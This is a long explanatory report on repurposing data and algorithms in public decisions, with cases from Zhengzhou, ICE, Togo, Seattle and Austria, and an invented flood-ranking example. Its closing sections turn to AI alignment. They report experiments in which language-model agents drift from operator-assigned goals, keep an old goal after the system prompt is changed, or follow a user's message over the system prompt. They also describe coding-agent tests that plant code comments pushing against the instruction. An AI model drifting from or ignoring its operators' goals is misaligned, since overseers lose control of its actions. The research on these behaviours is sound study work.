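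According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the city's disciplinary authorities counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 were already in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside Henan and found out their codes were red when they scanned the city's code from home. One woman in Zhengzhou said that the codes of four relatives registered in her household also turned red.

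The authorities blamed Feng Xianbin, director of social management in the city's epidemic prevention department, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. The two had decided on the red codes without authorisation and ordered three others, including the head of an office responsible for "stability maintenance" and an employee of the city's data bureau, to carry out the plan. Feng lost his post and his party title, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received lighter punishments.

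The officials changed only who received a red code, so the app, its colours and the checkpoints could all work as before. A guard at a railway station would see the same red screen for an infected passenger and for a healthy one with frozen savings, and would turn both away. This worked because people across the city had learned to obey a red code without asking why it had been issued.

To carry out the plan, someone also had to match a list of bank customers with the health records. The announcement did not explain how the officials got the banks' data. A Shanghai lawyer, Chen Zhi, pointed out that the penalties were internal party discipline and left open whether anyone would face legal consequences. Several depositors said they found the investigation unconvincing. The city was investigating its own officials, so its account of who gave the order deserves some caution.

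Publicity helped in the short term. After heavy media coverage, the codes of the woman in Zhengzhou and her relatives turned green on the same day they had turned red. But Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported on 8 July that more depositors had received red codes in the previous 24 hours. Many said theirs turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline. It is unclear whether someone had misused the system again. The city had punished five people, but a healthy person with a red code still had to persuade the city to change it.

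### A risk tool without a release option

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013. The tool was supposed to limit detention to migrants who might endanger the public or disappear before their case was decided. It scores each person on both risks, using criminal records, immigration records and an interview. A table then converts the two risk levels into a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

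Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the table from documents they obtained through a lawsuit. For people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, some of its entries changed as follows:

| Danger to the public | Risk of flight | Until January 2014 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
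| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that in June 2017 the agency also removed the tool's option to recommend release. From then on, the tool could either recommend detention without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor. Someone with low scores on both risks could have given the same answers in May and July of that year and received the same scores, but only the May assessment could have recommended release.

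ICE had already changed the scores as well as the table. In the first version, a single recent conviction for possessing drugs counted as a low danger to the public. In January 2014 the agency gave the offence more points and lowered the threshold for medium danger. The recommendation for a person with that conviction and a low flight risk changed from "release" to "supervisor decides", even if the person had done nothing new.

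ICE said the 2014 changes would bring the tool's recommendations closer to the decisions supervisors were already making, so that supervisors would override it less often. Evans and Koulish found no sign that the agency had relied on evidence about crimes committed by people it had released. The tool was meant to check officers' habits, but its recommendations were now being adjusted to match them. If ICE had judged the tool by how often supervisors agreed with it, the tool would have seemed better after the changes, whether or not it measured danger more accurately.

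The following year's changes replaced much of the flight-risk score, which kept its name but now largely measured whom the government most wanted to deport. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 were enough for the high-risk category. Having previously fled a deportation order no longer counted. The new date came from the Obama administration's list of enforcement priorities, and Evans and Koulish argue that it reveals little about whether someone will appear in court.

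A government is entitled to set such priorities. But when the law doesn't mandate detention, the rules require ICE officers to consider how dangerous each person is and how likely they are to flee. A score that replaces those risks with a policy preference makes this harder for a supervisor, especially one who doesn't know what the score now contains.

The effect of removing the release option is hard to isolate. After the change, the rate at which ICE detained people with no criminal history tripled, according to Reuters figures that Evans and Koulish cite. But enforcement policy had also changed. Koulish and Evans found that officers in New York had started to reject the tool's release recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed, so the new version may have followed practice more than it caused it. It did remove a small obstacle. Supervisors had to write down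 a reason when they rejected a recommendation, and once the tool stopped recommending release, they could detain a low-risk person without having to explain a disagreement with it.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, acknowledged the change after Reuters reported it. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the department said it wanted to match President Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". ICE maintained that the tool could still advise on bond, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. But Evans and Koulish's documents show that the agency had removed this advice in 2015.

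Migrants had little chance to notice any of this, because ICE doesn't show the tool's output to them, their lawyers or the immigration judges who review detention. When Evans, Koulish and others first requested the scoring rules, the department replied that it had no such records. A migrant could still ask a judge for release, but might wait weeks or months in detention for a hearing. Plaintiffs in a 2020 lawsuit against the New York office argued that releases should have risen since 2017, because more of the people arrested met ICE's own criteria for release (The Intercept, 2020).

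### Phone records and cash aid in Togo

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send cash to people who had lost income in the pandemic, but it had no up-to-date register of poor households. Phone companies had records of calls, texts and mobile payments, which they kept for their own business. Poorer people tend to use their phones differently from richer people, so the records could help identify who was poor.

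Emily Aiken and co-authors, who described the project in *Nature* in 2022, surveyed a sample of phone users about how much their households consumed and trained a model to predict consumption from phone records. When the programme expanded into rural areas, the government and GiveDirectly, the charity that later ran the flood payments in Nigeria, chose the poorest districts and then used the model to choose the poorest subscribers within them.

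The researchers judged the method mainly by its exclusion errors, the poor people it failed to select. Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 applicants are poor and there is money for 1,000 payments. A method that selects 600 of the poor excludes the other 400 and pays 400 people who are better off. Because the number of payments is fixed, reducing one error also reduces the other.

Choosing recipients by their phone records left out fewer poor people than the simpler option of choosing them by where they lived, but more than the researchers estimated a full register of households' circumstances would have. Togo could not have built such a register in time, so choosing by location was the realistic alternative. In a country that already had a good register, the same results would be a reason not to use phone records.

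Rotterdam trained its model on the results of old investigations because it already had them. The researchers in Togo also reused old records as inputs, but they collected a new target variable for the new job by surveying people's consumption. The survey let them measure how often the method failed before anyone had to rely on it for long. The method could not help people without a phone, and a phone survey would not reach them either.

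The same estimates could also serve the opposite purpose, as the relief costs could in the flood example. A lender, for instance, could use the estimates to refuse credit to the people the government had selected for aid.

### What separates good reuse from bad

As in Togo, people in Newark, New Jersey, have benefited from records collected for another purpose. An analysis of crime and land-use data there showed that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. The Markup reports that a housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. Kornweitz points out that Obermeyer and colleagues also repurposed a system when they used the hospital tool's data to uncover its racial bias.

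Testing is most useful when the people in charge want the new use to achieve something they can measure. Togo's government learned from testing what it gained over choosing by district, and a test would have given Plainfield a reason not to spend its money. Testing would not have protected the depositors in Henan, because the red codes did what the officials wanted. A test of the detention software against the executive order would not have identified the missing release option as a fault. In both cases, the people who needed protection had different aims from the people who would have designed the test.

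Those people first have to find out what has happened to them. A depositor could see a red code on a phone, compare it with other depositors' codes and contact a journalist within hours, but a migrant in detention never saw the recommendation. Disclosure isn't enough by itself, though. The department publicly confirmed that the release option was missing, and Koulish and Evans still described its absence as current practice in 2020.

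A right to object can also fail if it is too hard to use. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, examined the criminal records of 104 New Jersey residents and interviewed them about background checks by employers and landlords. Courts and police create these records to process cases, and private companies sell them for screening. Some records were wrong or misleading, and others were inaccessible to the people they described. Many residents gave up trying to correct their records. Arkansas's home-care recipients did better partly because they had lawyers and the state had broken its own rules on public notice.

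The cases are too few to prove that testing, disclosure and a right to challenge prevent harm, and the evidence for the most successful one comes largely from people who helped design it. These safeguards also don't necessarily let people challenge the decision to base flood protection on contribution. If the regional government in the flood example tested its contribution ranking, published the formula and let residents appeal, a household in District C could correct an error in its tax record, but it could not use that appeal to argue that tax should have no bearing on who gets protection from a flood.

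## Have public bodies ranked people by their contribution?

No public body is known to have ranked people for flood protection by the tax they pay, but some have done something similar with other kinds of help. The closest case in what people stood to lose is from the 1960s, when a committee in Seattle decided who would get a kidney machine partly by what each patient did for others. Austria's employment service came closest in method when it built a statistical model that would have kept people with poor job prospects out of its most expensive training.

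### Seattle's dialysis committee

Kidney failure kills quickly without dialysis, in which a machine cleans the patient's blood. Around 1960 the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner invented a shunt, a tube that let doctors connect the same patient to the machine repeatedly. This made long-term treatment possible, but Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* explains that Seattle had more medically eligible patients than it could treat. The early programme had 17 places, according to Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011), a short blog account.

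Doctors first decided which patients were medically suitable, and a committee of seven then chose among them. According to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, the county medical society picked a lawyer, a banker, a labour leader, a housewife, a minister, a government worker and a surgeon to represent society at large. The members were anonymous and unpaid.

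According to the blog Futility Closet, the committee considered whether a patient had a job, dependent children, an education and a record of achievement, and whether the patient might help others. Members also discussed each patient's personality and the strengths and weaknesses of the family. The blog is a weak source for these details, but the National Academies' *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991) confirms that the committee used "social worth" criteria and adds that other treatment centres limited access on similar grounds.

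In practice these criteria favoured men with steady jobs, small children and a wife at home, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Wives did worse, as did people of colour, unmarried people, the old, the very young and anyone slightly eccentric. A housewife with three children arguably did as much for others as her husband, but her work was less visible to the committee.

Some of the same facts also had a medical use. *Harveian Oration 2025* (2025), a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, calls Seattle's committee an "unsatisfactory experiment" and says that Stanley Shaldon, a British dialysis doctor, had similar preferences. He thought the patients best suited to long-term dialysis had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income. A patient with a car and a helpful spouse may well find it easier to keep up years of treatment. But a committee can also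 take a stable marriage as evidence of good character, and outsiders can't tell which use decided the case. An official could likewise read the flood tool's relief costs as a sign of need or of burden.

The shortage ended in 1972, when Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans, to people with kidney failure. Doctors and officials no longer had to ration dialysis by what patients could afford. The main concern became getting treatment to those who needed it, according to the National Academies. By then the committee had drawn fierce criticism, according to *What if some patients are more “important” than others?*, a paper on emergency care during the Covid pandemic. It notes that hospitals' current emergency rules do not consider patients' social and personal features.

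Congress ended the dialysis shortage without deciding who should come first in a shortage. Some public hospitals still have to choose which patients get dialysis. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* audits decisions made from 2008 to 2012 at Groote Schuur, a state hospital in Cape Town that then had about 150 dialysis places. A committee of doctors, nurses, a social worker and a manager assessed each new patient. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes the priority rules that the provincial government has formally adopted. The rules sort patients into three categories by medical and social factors. They are public and allow appeals.

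The Cape rules are mainly about how well a patient is likely to do after a kidney transplant, because the province can't afford to keep people on dialysis indefinitely. Seattle's committee came much closer to ranking people by contribution, because it considered what other people would gain from the patient as well as what the patient would gain from treatment. It compared patients with one another, and those it passed over were likely to die. But it used no formula or software, and it looked at work, family and character instead of tax.

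### Austria's three groups of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service began work in 2016 on a model to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published the method. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a number for each of a person's characteristics and turns the total, *z*, into a probability:

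chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The target variable in the published equation is whether a person works at least 90 days in the next seven months without a subsidy. The starting point is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling, a background in service jobs and no health problem that limits his work. He lives in a district with a good labour market, has worked at least three-quarters of the past four years and has not been registered as unemployed in that time. His total is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%. The model subtracts 0.14 for a woman, 0.13 for someone aged 30 to 49, 0.70 for someone of 50 or over, 0.15 for care duties and 0.67 for a health impairment. If nothing else about the person changes, the results are:

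| Jobseeker | Total | Chance of 90 days' work |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman under 30 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man under 30 with a health impairment | −0.57 | 36% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.60 | 35% |
| Woman aged 50 or over with care duties | −0.89 | 29% |

The model's final table of results includes care duties only for women. A father who looks after his children alone would therefore get the same score as a man with no children, while a mother in his position would get a lower one.

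These numbers describe what happened to past jobseekers, including any discrimination by employers. They show that women found work less often than men with similar records, not that women are worse workers. The model did not consider motivation, debt, addiction or housing, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

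The service planned to sort people into three groups. The high group would be people with a chance above 66% by the short-term measure. The low group would be those with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years, and everyone else would be in the middle group. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the high group would get help finding a job fast, and the middle group would get intensive support from the full range of services. The low group could use 90–95% of the measures but not the expensive specialist training.

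Because the middle group got the most support, a lower score could help or hurt. Suppose the man in the first row of the table had been unemployed once, briefly, in the past four years. The model adds 0.65 for that, perhaps because seasonal workers often go back to the same employer. His chance rises to 68%, and he enters the high group. A woman with the same record has a chance of 65% and stays in the middle group, where she gets more support. A similar disadvantage near the lower threshold could keep a woman out of the best training. Removing sex from the model would not clearly be fairer, since some women would lose support and others would gain it.

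The predictions were fairly accurate. Of the people whom the model put in the low group at the start of their unemployment, 85% did not reach 180 days of work. But the low group made up 4% of about 440,000 cases, so roughly 2,600 of its 17,600 cases would have reached 180 days. The share of people in the low group also rises with time out of work, and was 45% among those who had already been unemployed for a year.

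A more basic weakness is that the equation predicts a person's chance of work, not how much a course would improve it. Suppose a course would raise one jobseeker's chance from 45% to 55% and another's from 20% to 40%. The second would gain twice as much but could fall in the group that can't take the course. If the course would raise the second person's chance only from 20% to 22%, excluding them would save money and do them little harm. The second person's score is the same in both cases. People who miss the training may also stay unemployed longer, and their records would then lead the next version of the model to predict lower chances of work, a feedback loop like the one in police patrols.

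The service had tested the tool since late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory in January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned it from that date unless the service found a proper legal basis. The authority also argued that busy advisers might accept the score without question. That could break the rule against fully automated decisions in the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

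The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof. In December 2023 that court accepted that Austrian law allowed the service to process the data. But two weeks earlier the EU's top court had ruled, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if what happens next depends heavily on it. The Austrian judges cancelled the 2020 ruling and sent the case back to the lower court.

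The lower court ruled for the employment service on 1 September 2025. It found that advisers had to interview each person and could correct the score, and that their corrections could not be overwritten. It also found that managers could see if an adviser routinely accepted the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

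In autumn 2020 the service deleted the tool, the data and everything else it had developed, because the ban also covered storage. Its head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at about €2.5m and said the service would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. It is unclear how often advisers across the country would have overruled the tool, since it never became compulsory. The American doctors who could overrule a hospital's cost score barely changed the racial mix of the patients it selected.

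The model gave each jobseeker a score that partly reflected how soon they would earn money, and those with the lowest scores could not get the most expensive help. The aim was to get jobseekers into work, and a person's chance of work is not the same as their contribution. But an agency that wanted to rank people by future tax payments could start from nearly the same records.

### Which place suits this family?

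Predicted employment can also guide a decision without ranking anyone. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for choosing where in a country refugees should live. It trains a separate model for each location on the records of refugees who settled there, and uses it to predict how likely each new arrival is to find work there. It then combines the predictions for each family into the probability that at least one member finds work. For a couple with chances of 30% and 20%, that is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%, if one person finding work doesn't affect the other's chances.

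The last step assigns families to places so that the average of these probabilities is as high as possible, without sending any place more families than it can take. An invented case with two families and two towns, each with room for one family, shows why this differs from a ranking:

| | Chance of work in Town X | Chance of work in Town Y |
|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Family 2 | 50% | 10% |

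Both families would do better in Town X. The method sends Family 2 there, although its prospects are weaker, because it would lose much more than Family 1 by going elsewhere. The average chance is then 50%, though Family 1's chance is lower than it would be in Town X. An official who ranked families by their prospects would send Family 1 to Town X instead, and the average would be 35%.

Bansak and colleagues tested the method on past arrivals. For 919 refugees who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016, it raised the predicted employment rate after 90 days from 34% to 48%. For 888 people who came to Switzerland in 2013, it raised the predicted rate in their third year from 15% to 26%. These figures are estimates, and the researchers say a randomised trial would be a better test. A job within 90 days is a narrow goal, since some refugees might do better to learn the language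 first. The method can include refugees' own preferences, but governments had no systematic data on them.

The method ranks places for each family, and every family gets a place. With a different final step, the same predictions could rank families. A government that wanted to admit only the refugees most likely to find work could average each family's predicted chances of employment across all the towns and admit the families with the highest averages. The researchers don't propose this. Their method starts after a government has decided whom to admit, so the people with the weakest job prospects can also benefit from it.

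### Waiting times and local points

In November 2025, British ministers proposed an "earned settlement" plan that explicitly refers to contribution. Most migrants would wait ten years for the right to live in the country permanently, instead of the usual five. High earners would wait less, people who had claimed benefits would wait longer, and volunteering could shorten the wait. The government consulted on the plan until February 2026.

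The plan is a written rule, not an AI system, and an official or the migrant could work out the wait from a published list. It measures something closer to the flood tool's contribution metric than anything in Seattle or Austria, because it counts earnings in a person's favour and public spending against them. Unlike the flood tool, it compares each migrant with fixed conditions, so one migrant's high salary doesn't push another down a list, much as one flood project passing FEMA's benefit-cost test doesn't make another fail. The stakes also differ, because a longer wait can leave a family insecure for years, while a household at the bottom of a list for flood protection may drown before it is protected.

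China has no national score for every citizen, though its social credit system is often described that way. The 2014 national plan covered many separate schemes, a large share of them about whether companies obey the law. For individuals, the best-known national measure is a court blacklist of people who can pay a debt but ignore an order to do so. It can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets.

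Some cities tried giving residents points. Rongcheng, on China's east coast, started each adult with 1,000 points, deducted some for things like traffic offences and added some for good deeds such as volunteering. This was social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result. The European Union now bans some forms of it. The volunteering points rewarded a kind of contribution, but most of the scheme concerned obedience to rules, and clerks could apply such a list of points without AI.

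### Arguments for counting contribution

Reciprocity is probably the most intuitive argument for counting contribution. Taxpayers pay for levees, and it can seem unfair if those who paid most come last. Many countries already link state pensions to past payments, and few people find that shocking. But workers who pay into a pension scheme know in advance what their payments will buy. In the invented flood example, nobody told the residents of District C that their income tax would also affect their place in the queue. Reciprocity also normally asks people to do their share only if they can, so a disabled person who has never earned a wage hasn't violated it.

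A second argument looks ahead. If a government protects the people who pay most tax, it will have more money to protect everyone else later. This can be true, but it is an argument for counting the tax that a flood would destroy, which is a different quantity from the tax people pay. Suppose a flood would halve a district's tax payments for one year, and the government has time to protect only one district this season:

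| | District A | District B | District C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid per year | $12m | $45m | $8m |
| Probability of flood | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Expected tax loss avoided | $1.8m | $4.5m | $1.0m |
| Expected deaths avoided | 6.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Protecting B instead of A saves an extra $2.7m in tax revenue but leads to 5.4 more expected deaths, so the government would gain $500,000 for each additional expected death. American agencies usually value preventing a death at several million dollars or more. B also has more property to lose, but ordinary benefit-cost analysis already counts this without ranking the residents.

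The forward-looking argument works better in a narrower form. During a flood, it makes sense to rescue the crew of a lifeboat first if they can then rescue twenty others. The same reasoning can put nurses first in line for a vaccine. This priority lasts only as long as the emergency and depends on what a person can do in it, so a well-paid lawyer has no claim to it.

Defenders can also argue that an open rule is better than a hidden one. Officials without a formula may still favour people they consider useful, as Seattle's anonymous committee did. Austria's employment service published its numbers, so anyone can check how much the model subtracts for being a woman or over 50. If a contribution rule were published, voters could reject it and households could find errors in their records. But any other published rule, such as one based on expected deaths, would have the same advantage over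 secrecy.

### What a tax record leaves out

A ratio of tax paid to public spending received depends heavily on the period it covers. Take an invented woman who costs the public $10,000 a year until she turns 20, mostly for school. She then works for 45 years, paying $12,000 a year in tax and receiving $4,000 in services. From 65 she pays $3,000 a year and receives $24,000 in pension and health care. Ignoring interest and inflation, her score when she turns 70 could be any of these:

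| Period counted | Tax paid | Spending received | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her latest year | $3,000 | $24,000 | 0.13 |
| Since she started work | $555,000 | $300,000 | 1.85 |
| Since birth | $555,000 | $500,000 | 1.11 |
| Her whole life, if she dies at 85 | $600,000 | $860,000 | 0.70 |

Her score for the latest year puts her below the average resident of District C, who scores 0.25. Since she started work, however, she has paid in nearly twice what she has received. A flood agency would probably use the latest year, because that is what a tax office has on file, and a district full of retired people would then rank at the bottom. The lifetime figure avoids this, but every extra year of retirement lowers it. Her ratio would be 0.92 if she died at 75 and 0.57 if she lived to 95.

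Illness has a similar effect at any age. Suppose a man pays $8,000 a year in tax and receives $5,000 in services, a ratio of 1.6. After a stroke he pays $1,000 and needs care that costs $40,000, and his ratio drops to about 0.02. A ranking by contribution would move him down the list, even though the stroke also makes it harder for him to leave the house in a flood and would move him up a ranking by danger.

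Unpaid work doesn't appear in the figures. If his daughter gives up her job to look after him, she might pay $2,000 in tax and receive $6,000 in carer's benefits, for a ratio of 0.33. If her care saved the government the $40,000 and an agency counted that as a contribution, her ratio would be 7.0. Unpaid care like hers is common. In Ontario, home-care clients got almost five times as many hours of help from family and friends as from paid carers. An agency could try to add unpaid care to the formula, but it would have to decide what an hour is worth and find out who provides it. Austria's model did include care duties, but they lowered women's scores.

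Better accounting could fix some of these problems, but it could not address the objection that people's lives matter equally whatever they have paid, and that a government that protects its residents from drowning owes this protection to all of them. On this view, the Seattle committee would have been wrong even if it had judged every patient's usefulness perfectly. Someone who rejects the objection has to explain why flood protection should depend on past tax payments when firefighting does not.

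A government that treats everyone as having equal worth must still decide which of three districts to protect first. It could start where the most people would die or where each resident faces the greatest risk, and draw lots if two districts are in equal danger. Somebody still comes last under any of these rules, but the government can tell a resident of C that the reason was flood danger rather than how much people there contribute.

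## Would a well-aligned AI system go along with the change?

The software in the flood example only sorts a table, so it can't object when the government replaces expected deaths with tax paid, and it produces the new list. A more capable AI system could ask whether the official means to leave deaths out, or refuse to make the list. Whether a well-aligned system would do either depends partly on what "aligned" means, which researchers disagree about.

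### Aligned with whom?

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) defines alignment narrowly as an AI system trying to do what its operator wants. He treats working out what is right as a separate problem. By this definition, a system that ranks districts by contribution because the government asked it to is aligned, even if the policy is bad.

An aligned system can still fail, because the definition concerns what the system tries to do. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for an employer, believing the employer likes them. The assistant is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Similarly, a flood system could be aligned even if it put the wrong district first because it used an outdated death rate.

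Even this narrow kind of alignment would give residents some protection. Christiano expects an aligned system to judge when to ask a question, considering how important the decision is, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. In the gradual version of the flood example, an aligned system could have told the officials when they made the second amendment that their list no longer counted deaths. But if they had replied that they knew, it would have carried on.

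Whether an aligned system would go along with the change also depends on who its operator is. In Zhengzhou, two officials had bank depositors' health codes turned red without authorisation. A system aligned with the city might have questioned the order, while one aligned with those two officials would have carried it out.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system could align with. They would lead to different responses if an official asked for a contribution ranking:

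| The system aligns with | What it might do in the flood example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the formula exactly as typed, even if the official has swapped tax and spending by mistake |
| Intentions | Correct the mistake and rank by contribution |
| Revealed preferences | Infer an aim from the official's past choices, which may have favoured rich districts |
| Informed preferences | Do what the official would want if rational and aware of the likely deaths |
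| Interests | Do what is objectively good for the official or, in a group setting, for the people affected |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it |

Gabriel argues that it isn't enough for an AI to follow people's intentions, because people can intend harm. Better information doesn't solve this, since an official may know that a flood would kill eight times as large a share of residents in District C as in District B and still prefer to protect the district that pays more tax. Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with moral principles. Since people reasonably disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose them.

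*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2024) extends the idea to four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if, for example, it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense. In the flood example, the government is the user and the residents are part of society. A system whose list leaves C unprotected to help the treasury looks misaligned on this account.

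Much depends here on the word "disproportionately", and Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge that someone has to decide what it means. They look to democratic processes for guidance. An elected government could reply that it has already been through such a process, and that it represents society as well as being the user.

Gabriel and Keeling also discuss the view that people may use AI as they wish unless they harm others. They count it as harm to set back important interests in which people have rights. A government could say that putting C last harms nobody, because the list doesn't cause the flood. But on Gabriel and Keeling's account, that depends on whether C's residents have a right to protection on the same terms as everyone else, and supporters and opponents of a contribution ranking disagree about whether they do.

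Gabriel argues in the abstract of a later talk, *A Matter of Principle* (2025), that aiming for AI that is helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance where several parties are involved. The flood agency can protect only one district at a time, so any list leaves two districts waiting. Telling the system to be harmless doesn't determine which two should wait, so it needs a principle for choosing among the three.

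### Accident, misuse or structure

A contribution ranking also doesn't fit the usual picture of an AI failure. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides risks from AI into accidents, misuse and structure. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Misuse is unethical use, most clearly when it is malicious. Structural risks come from the incentives and circumstances under which people build and use AI, and can lead to harm even when the system works and nobody obviously misuses it.

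Their example of structural pressure is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, although the crash at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

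Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a change in one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the risk. If a minister orders the contribution ranking in one step, the answer is yes and the case is misuse, though the minister would deny that the policy is unethical. In the gradual version, each official had an ordinary reason for an amendment, and another official with the same budget and records would probably have approved it too, so the risk is largely structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the categories can overlap. For example, a minister may misuse a tool partly because a budget crisis makes it tempting.

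Alignment in Christiano's sense would mainly help prevent accidents. It could make misuse worse, because a system that carries out a harmful order competently does more damage than one that bungles it.

### What a language model changes

To make Google's river model grade households, someone would have to collect household records, choose a new target variable and train what would amount to a new model. With a language model, an official could supply the relief register and ask in one sentence for the households that cost the most to be moved to the bottom.

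This makes little difference for the table of three districts, since any spreadsheet can sort by tax paid. It matters more when the records are messy. Rotterdam's welfare model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a general comment, but a language model could read the comment and count any debts mentioned in it against the client.

A river model gives a flow for any valid set of weather data, but a language model can also refuse. It has tendencies from its training that nobody in the regional government chose. Experiments on how models respond to instructions give some idea of when these tendencies would hinder an official.

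### Do models keep to the goal they are given?

An AI agent could also abandon its goal without being told to, through goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model received a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, in its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes. The model then saw news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as higher profits, but contained no instruction to switch.

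The researchers measured how far this pressure reduced the share of the budget that a model invested in line with its goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. With a simple prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. A firmer prompt to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every model. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in the hardest test.

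In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They used an even more explicit prompt, which may account for part of the improvement over older models.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had them continue from the record of an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had drifted from its assigned goal. Some kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. A flood office could have the same problem when it replaced one agent with another. If the old agent had begun to favour cheap districts, the new one might treat its past decisions as the rule.

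Another of their tests is closer to the flood case because the operator changed the goal. After the models had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while a version of Claude that reasons before it acts mostly adopted the new one.

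The experiment suggests that a flood agent could keep ranking by expected deaths after an order to rank by contribution without acting on principle. The models that didn't switch may have missed the new prompt or given more weight to what they had been doing so far. An agent like that would be just as slow to accept a good change, such as the hospital tool's move from predicting cost alone to predicting a target that included health.

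Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the system prompt and a later user message give opposite goals. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models and the standard Claude mostly followed the user. So if a minister's office had written the system prompt, a clerk who typed a different goal into the chat might change the list with one model but not with another.

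Some of the most alarming figures on drift come from simulations. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that drift cuts the rate at which groups of agents complete their tasks from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath simulated 847 workflows by modelling how agents based on GPT-4 and two Claude models might behave, so the simulation's assumptions determine the result. The interpretation is also loose in places. Rath describes one part of his stability index as declining fastest, at 46%, and another as the most resilient, at 45%. The paper is useful as a list of things to monitor, but it doesn't show how often real agents drift.

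### When an instruction conflicts with a model's values

In the investment simulation, neither profit nor lower emissions is an obviously wrong goal. Ranking people by their contribution might conflict more sharply with what a model has learned to value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) examines such conflicts in agents that write software.

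In each run, an agent completed 12 programming tasks under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. The pairs of values were usefulness and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. The instruction for the first pair was either to pass on users' records with their personal details or to make the records anonymous. In half of the experiments, the researchers also planted code comments supporting the opposite value. These ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had objected to the use of personal details and that the company could face large fines.

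The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. They ran each combination of model, instruction and pressure ten times, for a total of 360 runs and 4,320 tasks. A program checked the code for signs that the agent had broken its instruction, and another language model looked for violations the agent had planned.

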